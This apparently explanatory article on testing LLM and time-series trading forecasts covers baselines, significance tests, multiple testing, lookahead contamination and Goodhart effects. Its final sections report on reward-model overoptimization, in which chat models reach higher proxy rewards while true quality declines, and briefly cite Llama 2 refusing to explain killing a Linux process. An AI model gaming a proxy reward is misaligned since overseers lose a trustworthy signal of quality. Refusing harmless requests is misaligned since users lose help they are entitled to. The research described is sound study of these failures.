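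Part of the loss came from the gap between buying and selling prices, which Zhang and colleagues put at 2 to 5 cents in many markets. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4% of what it spent. At the largest position the experiment allowed, 15% of the account, 27 such round trips would lose about 16% of the starting money even if market prices didn't move. But trading costs can't fully explain the loss, because the model with the fewest Kalshi trades (129) lost the most. Its forecasts were also poor. In the first five weeks, only 15.4% of its settled positions made money, compared with 51.9% for Grok 4.20, which had the smallest loss over that period.

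Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments. They may forecast better, but if other traders use them too, prices will already reflect much of what they predict.

The most accurate model sometimes also has the best trading results after costs. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) compared five language models and a sentiment dictionary on company news. The models learned to predict whether a stock would beat the market over the three trading days after each article became available to traders. In the final test, from June 2024 to January 2026, LLaMA-3 was the most accurate, and its portfolio had the highest Sharpe ratio after costs of 5 basis points per trade.

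The study's design makes this agreement more likely. The training labels came from later returns rather than people's judgements of an article's tone, so accuracy measured something close to what a trader needs. The study also applied the same trading rule to every model's scores. For news published after the market opened, trading began the next day, so a signal had to last overnight to be useful.

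The cost assumption may be too low for some stocks. Kirtac included stocks whose buying and selling prices differed by up to 20%. A 1% gap costs about 50 basis points each way, ten times the assumed cost. Weighting the portfolios by company size should reduce this problem, since large companies usually have much smaller gaps. Kirtac also limited each trade to a fixed share of the stock's daily trading volume, because a strategy that works with a small amount of money may not work with a large one. If the limit were 5%, a fund could trade only $2,500 a day in a stock with a daily volume of $50,000, the minimum in the study.

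### Training on the decision itself

A better forecast doesn't guarantee a better trade, so another option is to train the model on the result of the trade. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a loss for this called "smart predict, then optimize". It measures regret, which is how much worse the decision based on the forecast turned out than the best decision in hindsight.

Take the choice between buying one share and doing nothing. Let $r$ be the share's actual return after costs and $\hat r$ the forecast of it. The regret is

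$$\ell(\hat r, r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r \text{ and } r \text{ have the same sign} \\ |r| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the share returns 2% after costs, forecasts of 0.1% and 5% both have zero regret because both lead to buying it. A forecast of −0.1% has a regret of 2% because it leads to not buying. The loss penalises errors only when they change the decision, in proportion to the money lost or forgone.

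Like rank correlation, this loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't train a model. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a smoother upper bound, which in this case becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ |r| - 2\hat r\,\operatorname{sign}(r)\right)$$

The replacement loss falls steadily as the forecast moves in the right direction and reaches zero once the forecast is at least half the actual return. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising it leads to the right decision under certain conditions, including that outcomes are symmetric around their mean.

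Asset A in the earlier example, which usually loses 1.6% after costs but earns 0.5% on average, does not meet this condition. Its expected replacement loss is lowest at a forecast of −0.8%, so a trader using that forecast wouldn't buy. A model trained on squared error would learn the mean of +0.5%, and the trader would correctly buy.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the gradient problem by using profit as a reward. Deng and colleagues mention a related 2025 system, SAPPO, which combines reinforcement learning for portfolio management with sentiment analysis by a language model. Their own method does not do this, because its portfolio optimiser is a separate step.

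A good reason to keep the steps separate is that profit is a noisier training target than squared error. Every observation helps to fit a forecast, including those on days when nobody would trade. If a trader bets an equal amount on the sign of each forecast, detecting the same weak signal takes about 57% more observations from profits than from a regression of returns on forecasts. The difference is far greater when costs rule out all but the largest forecasts. In the earlier case, where fewer than one forecast in a thousand was worth acting on, detecting the signal from profits before costs would take about 90 times as many observations as the regression.

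Keeping the steps separate also means that if a broker raises its fees, the user can put the new cost into the optimiser without retraining the model. But the forecasts need to be on the right scale, and the optimiser has to allow for trading costs and limit large bets. Otherwise it can make expensive trades based on noise, which may be what happened with the random rankings in the FinRankGRPO experiment.

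Training on the decision is more attractive when the model is too simple to fit the whole distribution and the costs are stable. Larger errors far from the threshold can then be worth accepting to get more decisions right near it. A school that checks essays with more than a 10% chance of a wrong grade will still check an essay if the model mistakes a 60% chance for 90%, but not if it mistakes 12% for 8%. Grading also has a much stronger signal than daily stock returns, so training on the decision could take far fewer examples.

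## Testing whether the forecast has skill

A forecast with no skill can look good in a backtest, whatever loss the developers used to train the model. The easiest check is to compare the forecast with simple baselines. After that, a researcher can work out what a forecast with no skill would score on the metric, allow for the number of variants tried, look for contamination, and compare the profits with those of random trades.

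*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* applied most of these checks to the same forecasts. Its main test covered five pretrained time-series models, including versions of Chronos and TimesFM, with no further training. The models forecast the returns of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures (contracts on the future level of a share index) over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Each model received the recent history in four forms, which made 160 combinations of model, index, time horizon and input form.

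### Simple baselines

The simplest baseline for a price forecast is no change, or a return of zero. None of the 160 combinations had a lower mean absolute error than this baseline on the main test set, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026. The best had an error 0.7% higher, and every 95% interval lay entirely in the range where the error is higher than the baseline's. A second test on 39 days in September and October 2026 gave the same result for all 120 combinations it covered.

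The same models' forecasts of the price itself had a correlation above 0.9996 with the actual price, but a forecast that the price would not change had an even higher correlation. Prices vary far more over two years than over half an hour, so any forecast that starts from the current price will have a correlation close to 1.

Ridge regression is a harder baseline because it can use the same inputs as the model. In the futures study, its error was between 0.994 and 1.002 times that of a no-change forecast, and none of the 80 combinations compared with it did better. A baseline can also show which part of a system makes its forecasts accurate. Moirai 2.0 forecast five-minute volatility in Nasdaq futures with an error 2.9% lower than that of a standard volatility regression. But the study had scaled the model's input by a moving average of recent squared returns, and that average alone had an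 error 4.5% lower than the regression's.

The market price is the baseline for an event with a traded contract. Only two of the 23 models in Prophet Arena had a better Brier score than the market price.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

If a forecast does beat a baseline, the Diebold–Mariano test estimates whether the difference could be luck. For each date $t$, subtract the model's loss from the baseline's loss to get $d_t$, then divide the average difference by its standard error:

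$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\operatorname{se}(\bar d)}$$

With this sign convention, a value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Suppose the model's squared error is lower by 0.02 on average over 250 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{250} = 0.0126$ and the statistic is 1.6, just short of significance.

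That calculation assumes the differences are independent. If a model forecasts the next 20 days' return every day, consecutive forecasts share 19 of those days, and 250 forecasts contain only about 12 separate periods. Researchers usually correct for this overlap with the Newey–West method, which adds the covariance between nearby differences to the variance. They also need to state which loss they used and which forecast's loss they subtracted from the other's, which Sodha's paper did not do.

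Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, compared six pretrained models with five networks trained from scratch. They forecast returns over 20 business days for five US stocks, using two definitions of return. A pretrained model did best in eight of the ten tasks. But only Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Alphabet were significantly better than a forecast of zero under the Diebold–Mariano test, so ranking first among the eleven models was weak evidence of skill.

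### What a worthless forecast scores

A forecast with no skill doesn't always score zero. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* also measured rank IC within each day, comparing the order of the day's forecasts with the order of the returns that followed. A trivial rule that predicts the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes scored +0.35 at 30 minutes and +0.60 at 120 minutes. When forecasts from all days were ranked together, the rule's correlation was slightly negative.

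A day with two forecasts shows how this happens. Suppose that price moves are pure noise, which no rule can predict, and that a rule forecasts lower returns at higher prices. If the price rises after the first forecast, the second forecast is lower than the first. The first outcome is positive, so it is probably higher than the second. If the price falls, both comparisons reverse. With independent, bell-shaped moves, the rule ranks the two outcomes correctly 75% of the time, for an average rank correlation of 0.5.

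To set a benchmark, the study kept the size of every one-minute return, randomized its sign and recalculated the score, repeating this 200 times. Direction is unpredictable in such data, yet the trivial rule averaged +0.33 at 30 minutes, about 95% of its score on the real data. In 9% of the runs, it scored at least as high as on the real data.

This also casts doubt on Kronos-small, a separately tested model pretrained on financial data. It had a within-day rank IC of +0.19 on the development data, but its error was 1.72 times that of a no-change forecast, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the trivial rule.

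Ranking many stocks at the same moment avoids this bias because no forecast is made later than another. Results still vary by chance, and a researcher can measure how much by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the stocks on each date.

### The best of 100 worthless prompts

Suppose a researcher tries 100 prompts, none of which has any skill, on a test where the standard error of rank IC is 0.015. This is roughly the figure for the 314 weeks of the FinRankGRPO test. If the scores are independent and bell-shaped, the highest of 100 will be 2.51 standard errors above zero on average:

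$$2.51 \times 0.015 \approx 0.038$$

That is twice the best method's score of 0.018 in the FinRankGRPO test. The last column below gives the score that the best prompt would exceed by luck only 5% of the time.

| Worthless prompts tried | Average score of the best | 5% threshold for the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

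Real prompts are often variations on one another, so their scores tend to be correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 scores averages only 0.017, so a correction that assumes independence would be too strict.

Hansen's test for superior predictive ability allows for this overlap. It divides each variant's average improvement over the baseline by its standard error and records the largest result, or zero if no variant improved. It then builds many artificial test periods by drawing days at random, with replacement, from the real one. It adjusts the results so that no variant has a true advantage, and records the largest improvement in each artificial period. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this is at least as large as the real one. Drawing whole days preserves the correlations between variants. The test also limits the influence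 of clearly bad variants, so adding them doesn't hide a good one.

The futures study ran this test on 60 combinations in each market. None of them beat the no-change forecast, so the largest improvement was zero and the p-value was 1.000 in both markets.

Repeated runs of one model also count as attempts. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade US stocks in a simulation. Returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points between two runs that differed only in the random seed, and by 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. Rerunning a model a few times and reporting the best result can therefore easily change its rank.

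The simplest protection is to choose the variant on one period and test it once on another. Publishing the plan beforehand (preregistration) lets others check that this happened. The futures study preregistered its plan only locally, recording time-stamped digital fingerprints in the author's own logs. According to those logs, the author froze the plan on 2 November 2026, fixed the final tests on 4 November and opened the main test set about five hours later. No third party held a copy and the earlier versions of the plan no longer exist, so outsiders can't verify what it originally said. I would worry more about this if the result had been positive, because trying extra variants without reporting them makes a false success more likely.

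### What the futures study could not have detected

A negative result is informative only if the test could have found a signal. To check this, *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* planted signals in real data. It kept the sizes of the one-minute returns but replaced their signs with a sequence in which each sign was more likely than not to repeat the previous one. It made eleven versions of each series, each with 2,000 forecasts.

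A forecaster counted as detecting the signal if it had a lower absolute error than a no-change forecast, a significant Diebold–Mariano result on squared error, and a significant rank correlation. The table shows how many times out of eleven each forecaster detected the signal. The oracle is a forecast made with knowledge of the planted rule.

| Market and horizon | Chance that a sign repeats | Oracle | Ridge | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
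|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge had an advantage because it trained on data with the same planted pattern. The pretrained models picked up some of the signal. At five minutes and 80%, their rank correlations were about two-thirds of the oracle's, and they mostly failed on the Diebold–Mariano condition.

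When signs repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the oracle rarely passed. If all moves were the same size, a 60% repeat rate would give the best five-minute forecast a correlation of about 0.1 with returns, five times the 0.02 typical of stock forecasts. The study therefore can't rule out skill of the size investors usually look for.

The results don't rule out profit either. For a simple rule that trades in the direction of each forecast, the upper 95% bound on profit before costs exceeded the trading cost in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P ones. The results do establish that the models' unadjusted forecasts were less accurate than a forecast of no change. Much of this error came from the size of the forecasts. Even with the forecasts rescaled using hindsight on the development data, the lowest error was 0.9965 times that of forecasting no change, a 0.35% improvement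 when the plan required 0.5%.

### When the training text contains the outcome

A backtest can also leak future information through its data. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after good company news and sells it short after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when he used publication times and traded at the next opening price. Matching by date had let the rule trade at the 4 p.m. close on 178 headlines published after the close.

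Careful timestamps don't prevent leakage if the model's weights already contain the outcome. News articles, annual reviews and analysts' notes describe an event and then what the share price did next. Learning that sequence lowers the model's next-token loss, so pretraining rewards recalling the outcome. This recall invalidates a test in which the model is supposed to forecast the price using only information available the day before.

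Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this with a recall query. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They supplied no news. The measure of recall is

$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July. When asked about 29 July, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Average lookahead propensity (LAP) peaked at 0.88 in 2020. For 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries.

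Gao and colleagues then had the model classify 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the stock. Each step towards "good" was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was zero and 0.30 points higher when LAP was one. The difference between these effects was statistically significant before the training cutoff (t = 3.64) but not after it (t = 1.06).

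The later test adds little because LAP hardly varied after the cutoff. The days the model has memorized are also likely to be days of big news, when headlines may really matter more. The headline signal also persisted in 2024, when each step up in the signal went with a return 0.44 points higher. I think contamination probably inflated the earlier results but can't fully explain them.

Even slight recall of past outcomes can outweigh a realistic signal. In Wang's test, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed 20-day stock moves in 2022 without being given any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. A score made of 97% noise and 3% recall as accurate as the 2022 guesses would have a correlation of about 0.02 with returns.

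However, training on later data doesn't always improve a backtest. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) forecast US market returns with the yearly versions of Chronos and TimesFM that Rahimikia and colleagues had trained from scratch. They compared a version trained only on earlier data with versions whose training ran past the forecast date. The later versions had higher squared error in 18 of 20 comparisons, though with worldwide training data the typical later version did slightly better. These models receive a series of numbers without a company name or date, so they have fewer cues for recalling the outcome than a language model does. Chen and colleagues still regard such a backtest as invalid, and I agree, but how much it overstates skill has to be measured.

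*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from the model's memory of past returns, then uses it as a benchmark to test whether the forecasts add anything beyond memory.

### Removing the contamination

The cleanest remedy is to forecast outcomes that nobody knows yet, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic statistics before their release. The paper cites earlier evidence that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly stops it from using later facts.

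But fresh data accumulate slowly. With weekly rankings of 15 funds, a true rank correlation of 0.02 would take about 710 weeks, or nearly 14 years, to reach two standard errors above zero. Daily rankings of hundreds of stocks can be tested much faster. If the daily rank IC varied as much as the monthly figures in the LambdaRankIC test, about 120 independent days would be enough.

Another option is to hide the identities. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) uses a prompt to replace names, places, industries, products, dates and all numbers. This is drastic, because profit growth of 2% and 40% may then look the same. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that anonymising can remove more signal than bias, especially when it removes numbers and relationships between companies.

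*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses a milder version that hides tickers and proper names but keeps the technical indicators. The absolute value of the system's rank IC was 0.015, and it fell to 0.0004 when Jeon and Lee shuffled the scores among stocks. They take this as evidence of a legitimate signal, but shuffling removes the effect of leaked information as well as that of real skill, so the drop doesn't show which one produced the signal. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that the test doesn't exclude every kind of leak.

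Developers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. *MemGuard-Alpha* puts the cost of training a leading model this way at millions of dollars, and newer models would soon outperform that model.

A cheaper approach changes the token scores during decoding. Merchant (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, fine-tunes two small models, one on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) explains the idea as an approximation to retraining. In its linear form, the large model's scores $\ell_{\text{large}}$ become

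$$\ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{keep}} - \ell_{\text{forget}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the small model trained on the unwanted text favours "up" much more than the other one does, the adjustment lowers the large model's score for "up". This works only if the unwanted text affects the small and large models in similar ways.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a single model instead. Their method, FinCAD, runs it once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of the stock, then combines the scores:

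$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose the score for "buy" exceeds the score for "sell" by 1 with the data and by 2 with the memory prompt. If these are the only two answers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the probability of "buy" drops from 73% to 62%. FinCAD raises $\alpha$ on dates when the model is unusually confident from memory alone.

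For five very large US companies, FinCAD reduced average simulated returns for 2010–2020 by 19% for Phi-4 and 45% for Qwen2.5-14B. The largest average reduction among the five models was 67%. Lower returns alone don't prove that the method removed memory, because a method that damaged the model would lower them too. Phi-4's results for 2025 were unchanged, but only because $\alpha$ was zero on every day of that year.

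A better test is whether the corrected backtest predicts which models do well later. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and compared that order with the order in 2025. They averaged the rank correlation over every possible group of seven models.

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 backtest | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Anonymised names | 0.547 |
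| Stronger instruction not to look ahead | 0.482 |

FinCAD's gain of 0.067 is small given that it comes from eleven models, each run with one random seed. The two simpler remedies made the backtest a worse guide to 2025. Li and colleagues say FinCAD removes only part of the bias, and they haven't tested it on models with more than 14 billion weights.

### Profit against random trades

In the futures study, Kronos-small also made one forecast a day for the Nasdaq-100. Over 349 trading sessions, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's return (*p* = 0.015), which looks like skill. The study then simulated buying or selling one small futures contract according to the sign of each forecast.

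| Trading rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | $4,682 |
| Always buy | $13,587 |
| Random directions, 95th percentile of 200 trials | $16,219 |

Trading on the forecast earned about a third as much as always buying. Costs explain little of the gap, since 349 round trips at $1.70 each come to $593. A more likely reason is that rank correlation measures whether the forecast puts the days in the right order, while the trading rule makes money only if the forecast correctly predicts whether the price will rise or fall. In a rising market, a forecast can correctly rank a day below average, but selling that day still loses money if the price rises slightly.

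Even always buying didn't reach the top 5% of the random trades, which shows how much luck is involved. In a later test of 119 sessions, the forecast's rank correlation was −0.008. On S&P 500 futures in the same period, the forecast passed both trading tests and had a rank correlation of 0.228, but the study makes no claim for this result because the test was secondary and the main one had failed.

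A random-trade test should randomize only the choice that is supposed to show skill. Wang compared each decision by a language model with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A run's average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected without skill, and he concludes that the models did no better than chance.

He also regressed each run's daily returns on those of the whole market and of small, fast-growing and recently successful companies. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, the average return that these exposures don't explain. But each run lasted about a year. If the unexplained returns had an annual volatility of 10%, the standard error of alpha would be about 10 percentage points, so the regression would miss a useful advantage of 5 points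 a year.

Removing the headlines gave more direct evidence about where the returns came from. Most of the models had favoured stocks with positive news, but the two that Wang tested without headlines had returns just as high.

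## The same failure in other proxy objectives

A researcher who tests 100 prompts and keeps the one with the best backtest is using the backtest as a proxy objective for future profit. Next-token likelihood is also a proxy objective when someone chooses a language model for forecasting because of its low pretraining loss, but likelihood and backtests fail for different reasons.

Likelihood does not closely track forecasting skill. Better grammar and general knowledge can lower a model's loss by 0.1 nats without improving its forecasts. That reduction is 500 times what a correlation of 0.02 with returns would bring. A backtest of a single prompt chosen in advance tracks skill, though noisily. If the researcher backtests many prompts and keeps the best one, its result is misleading.

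Training on a reward can also break a relationship that used to hold. Guo and colleagues' BETA score is an example when applied to the earlier stock, which rises 5% with probability 0.55 and otherwise falls 5%.

| Forecast | Average BETA score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25.00 |
| +0.5% | 10 | 24.75 |
| +1% | 18 | 25.00 |
| +2% | 31 | 27.00 |
| +5% | 55 | 45.00 |

The score and the error both improve as the forecast rises to +0.5%, the true mean. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the error grows. A researcher who saw only forecasts below 0.5% would think the score was a perfect guide to squared error.

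### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which the table matches with examples from return forecasting.

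| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on a noisy measure also selects the noise | The best of 100 backtests owes much of its score to luck |
| Extremal | Selection reaches extreme cases, where the old relationship no longer holds | The BETA score agrees with squared error only for small forecasts |
| Causal | Acting on the measure, or on something connected to it, changes the relationship | A large fund's purchases push up the price it pays |
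| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A vendor runs hundreds of backtests and shows clients the best one |

None of the four describes a plain pretrained model asked for a forecast. Likelihood was not closely related to forecasting skill to begin with, so optimising it very hard in pretraining did not make a close relationship break down.

Regressional Goodhart fits the choice of prompts best. Suppose that the prompts' true rank ICs $G$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_G^2$, and that the backtest adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If both are bell-shaped, a prompt with a measured score of $m$ has an expected true rank IC of

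$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

If the true rank ICs of 100 prompts have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and the backtest measures each with a standard error of 0.015, true differences among prompts account for one-tenth of the variance in backtest scores. The best-scoring prompt will have a backtest rank IC of about 0.050 on average, but its expected true rank IC is 0.014. The backtest overstates that prompt's skill more than threefold, though the prompt is still a better choice than an average one.

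Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to correct for, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because nobody can remove the noise, but Bayes' rule gives the expected overstatement and a fresh test period gives an unbiased score.

The formula depends on the noise being bell-shaped. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies, and long tails are the dangerous case. If one prompt in 100 makes an enormous backtest profit from a single lucky trade, that prompt will rank first whatever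 its skill, and the comparison will be no help in choosing a prompt.

Causal Goodhart can arise from trading on a prompt's forecasts, but not from choosing among finished prompts, since that choice leaves each prompt's forecasts unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Sodha's instruction to use realistic dispersion also comes close to causal Goodhart. Well-informed forecasts vary more than poorly informed ones, but telling a model to spread out its forecasts gives it no new information.

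### Accurate predictions and bad control

The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning. There, a program learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state $s'$ of a system from its current state $s$ and an action $a$. A controller then uses the model to plan the actions with the highest total reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the two steps as separate optimisations:

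$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

The first step, likelihood training, does not use reward. Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to achieve higher reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

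They also searched for a model with a good likelihood and a poor reward. They took a cart model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions barely changed except at one moment, when a small error tipped the pole over. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

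*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a related result for models that are too simple to fit everything. Suppose each of two actions produces ten yes-or-no outcomes and only the first earns a reward. Action 1 earns it with probability 0.6, and its other nine outcomes are each "yes" with probability 0.2. For action 2 the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7. If the model has only one probability per action to cover all ten outcomes, maximum likelihood sets it to the average:

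$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{0.6 + 9\times 0.2}{10} = 0.24 \qquad\qquad \hat\theta_2 = \frac{0.4 + 9\times 0.7}{10} = 0.67$$

A controller using this model will choose action 2, although action 1 earns the reward more often. A second parameter for the first outcome would help, but more data wouldn't. Stock returns are a similarly small part of pretraining text, but a language model with billions of weights is much less restricted than the model in this example.

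Lambert and colleagues' remedy gave more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. A later method, value-gradient weighted model learning, avoids this requirement. It scales prediction errors according to how strongly they affect the current estimate of future reward (*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, 2026). Training a forecaster on trading regret follows the same idea.

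The problem persists in newer systems. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), the validation loss of a simulated lunar lander model kept improving, while the reward from planning with the model sometimes rose and then collapsed. One possible reason is that a planner selects the actions with the highest predicted reward, which tend to be actions whose reward the model overestimates. This selection effect would add to the original mismatch. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers repeat the mismatch when they judge such models mainly by the quality of their generated images and videos.

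### Learning from human feedback

Developers of chat models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's reward. With scores $r_c$ for the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}\right)$$

which is RankNet's loss for a pair of stocks. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, print the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the model to prefer rejected answers and is presumably a slip.

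"The Alignment Ceiling" describes three links that can fail: between the reward model and the chat model it trains, between the reward model and the final evaluation, and between the chat model's training and that evaluation. One of its examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Reward models typically agree with people on 60% to 75% of held-out pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of only 0.2 to 0.5 if the pairs are representative and have no ties.

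Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that next-token prediction is also mismatched with evaluation, because evaluations judge whole answers. They worry more about reward, because developers tend to treat a rising reward as direct evidence of a better model. They argue for measuring the links between training objectives and evaluation results, but don't measure them in the paper.

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chat models of similar quality. Quality dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the chat model, or was trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better chat models. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy is therefore similar to choosing a forecaster by its rank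 IC, in that a higher score may not lead to a better result.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising a proxy objective. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", scores. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

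They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original, which for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score was approximately

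$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers. Drawing 60,000 answers would reduce the gain to 0.66, even though the winning answer would have a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its forecasts on up to 60,000.

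Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are better in its training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so when answers have become far too long. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline, because with bell-shaped noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, as in the prompt example.

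*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used GPT-3 models, but later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions by grading its answers against written criteria. On a different set of medical questions, the model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%.

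### How far to optimise

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

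where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any other answer. The logarithm appears because the best of many bell-shaped draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If every answer is relevant, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

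The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, the $R^2$ was 0.992, not significantly different from the 0.990 for $\ln M$ without the square root. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. With noisy preference labels, some fits were below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract, with the lowest at 94.7%. The rule still needs to be tested with human preferences, because the gold score came from a model.

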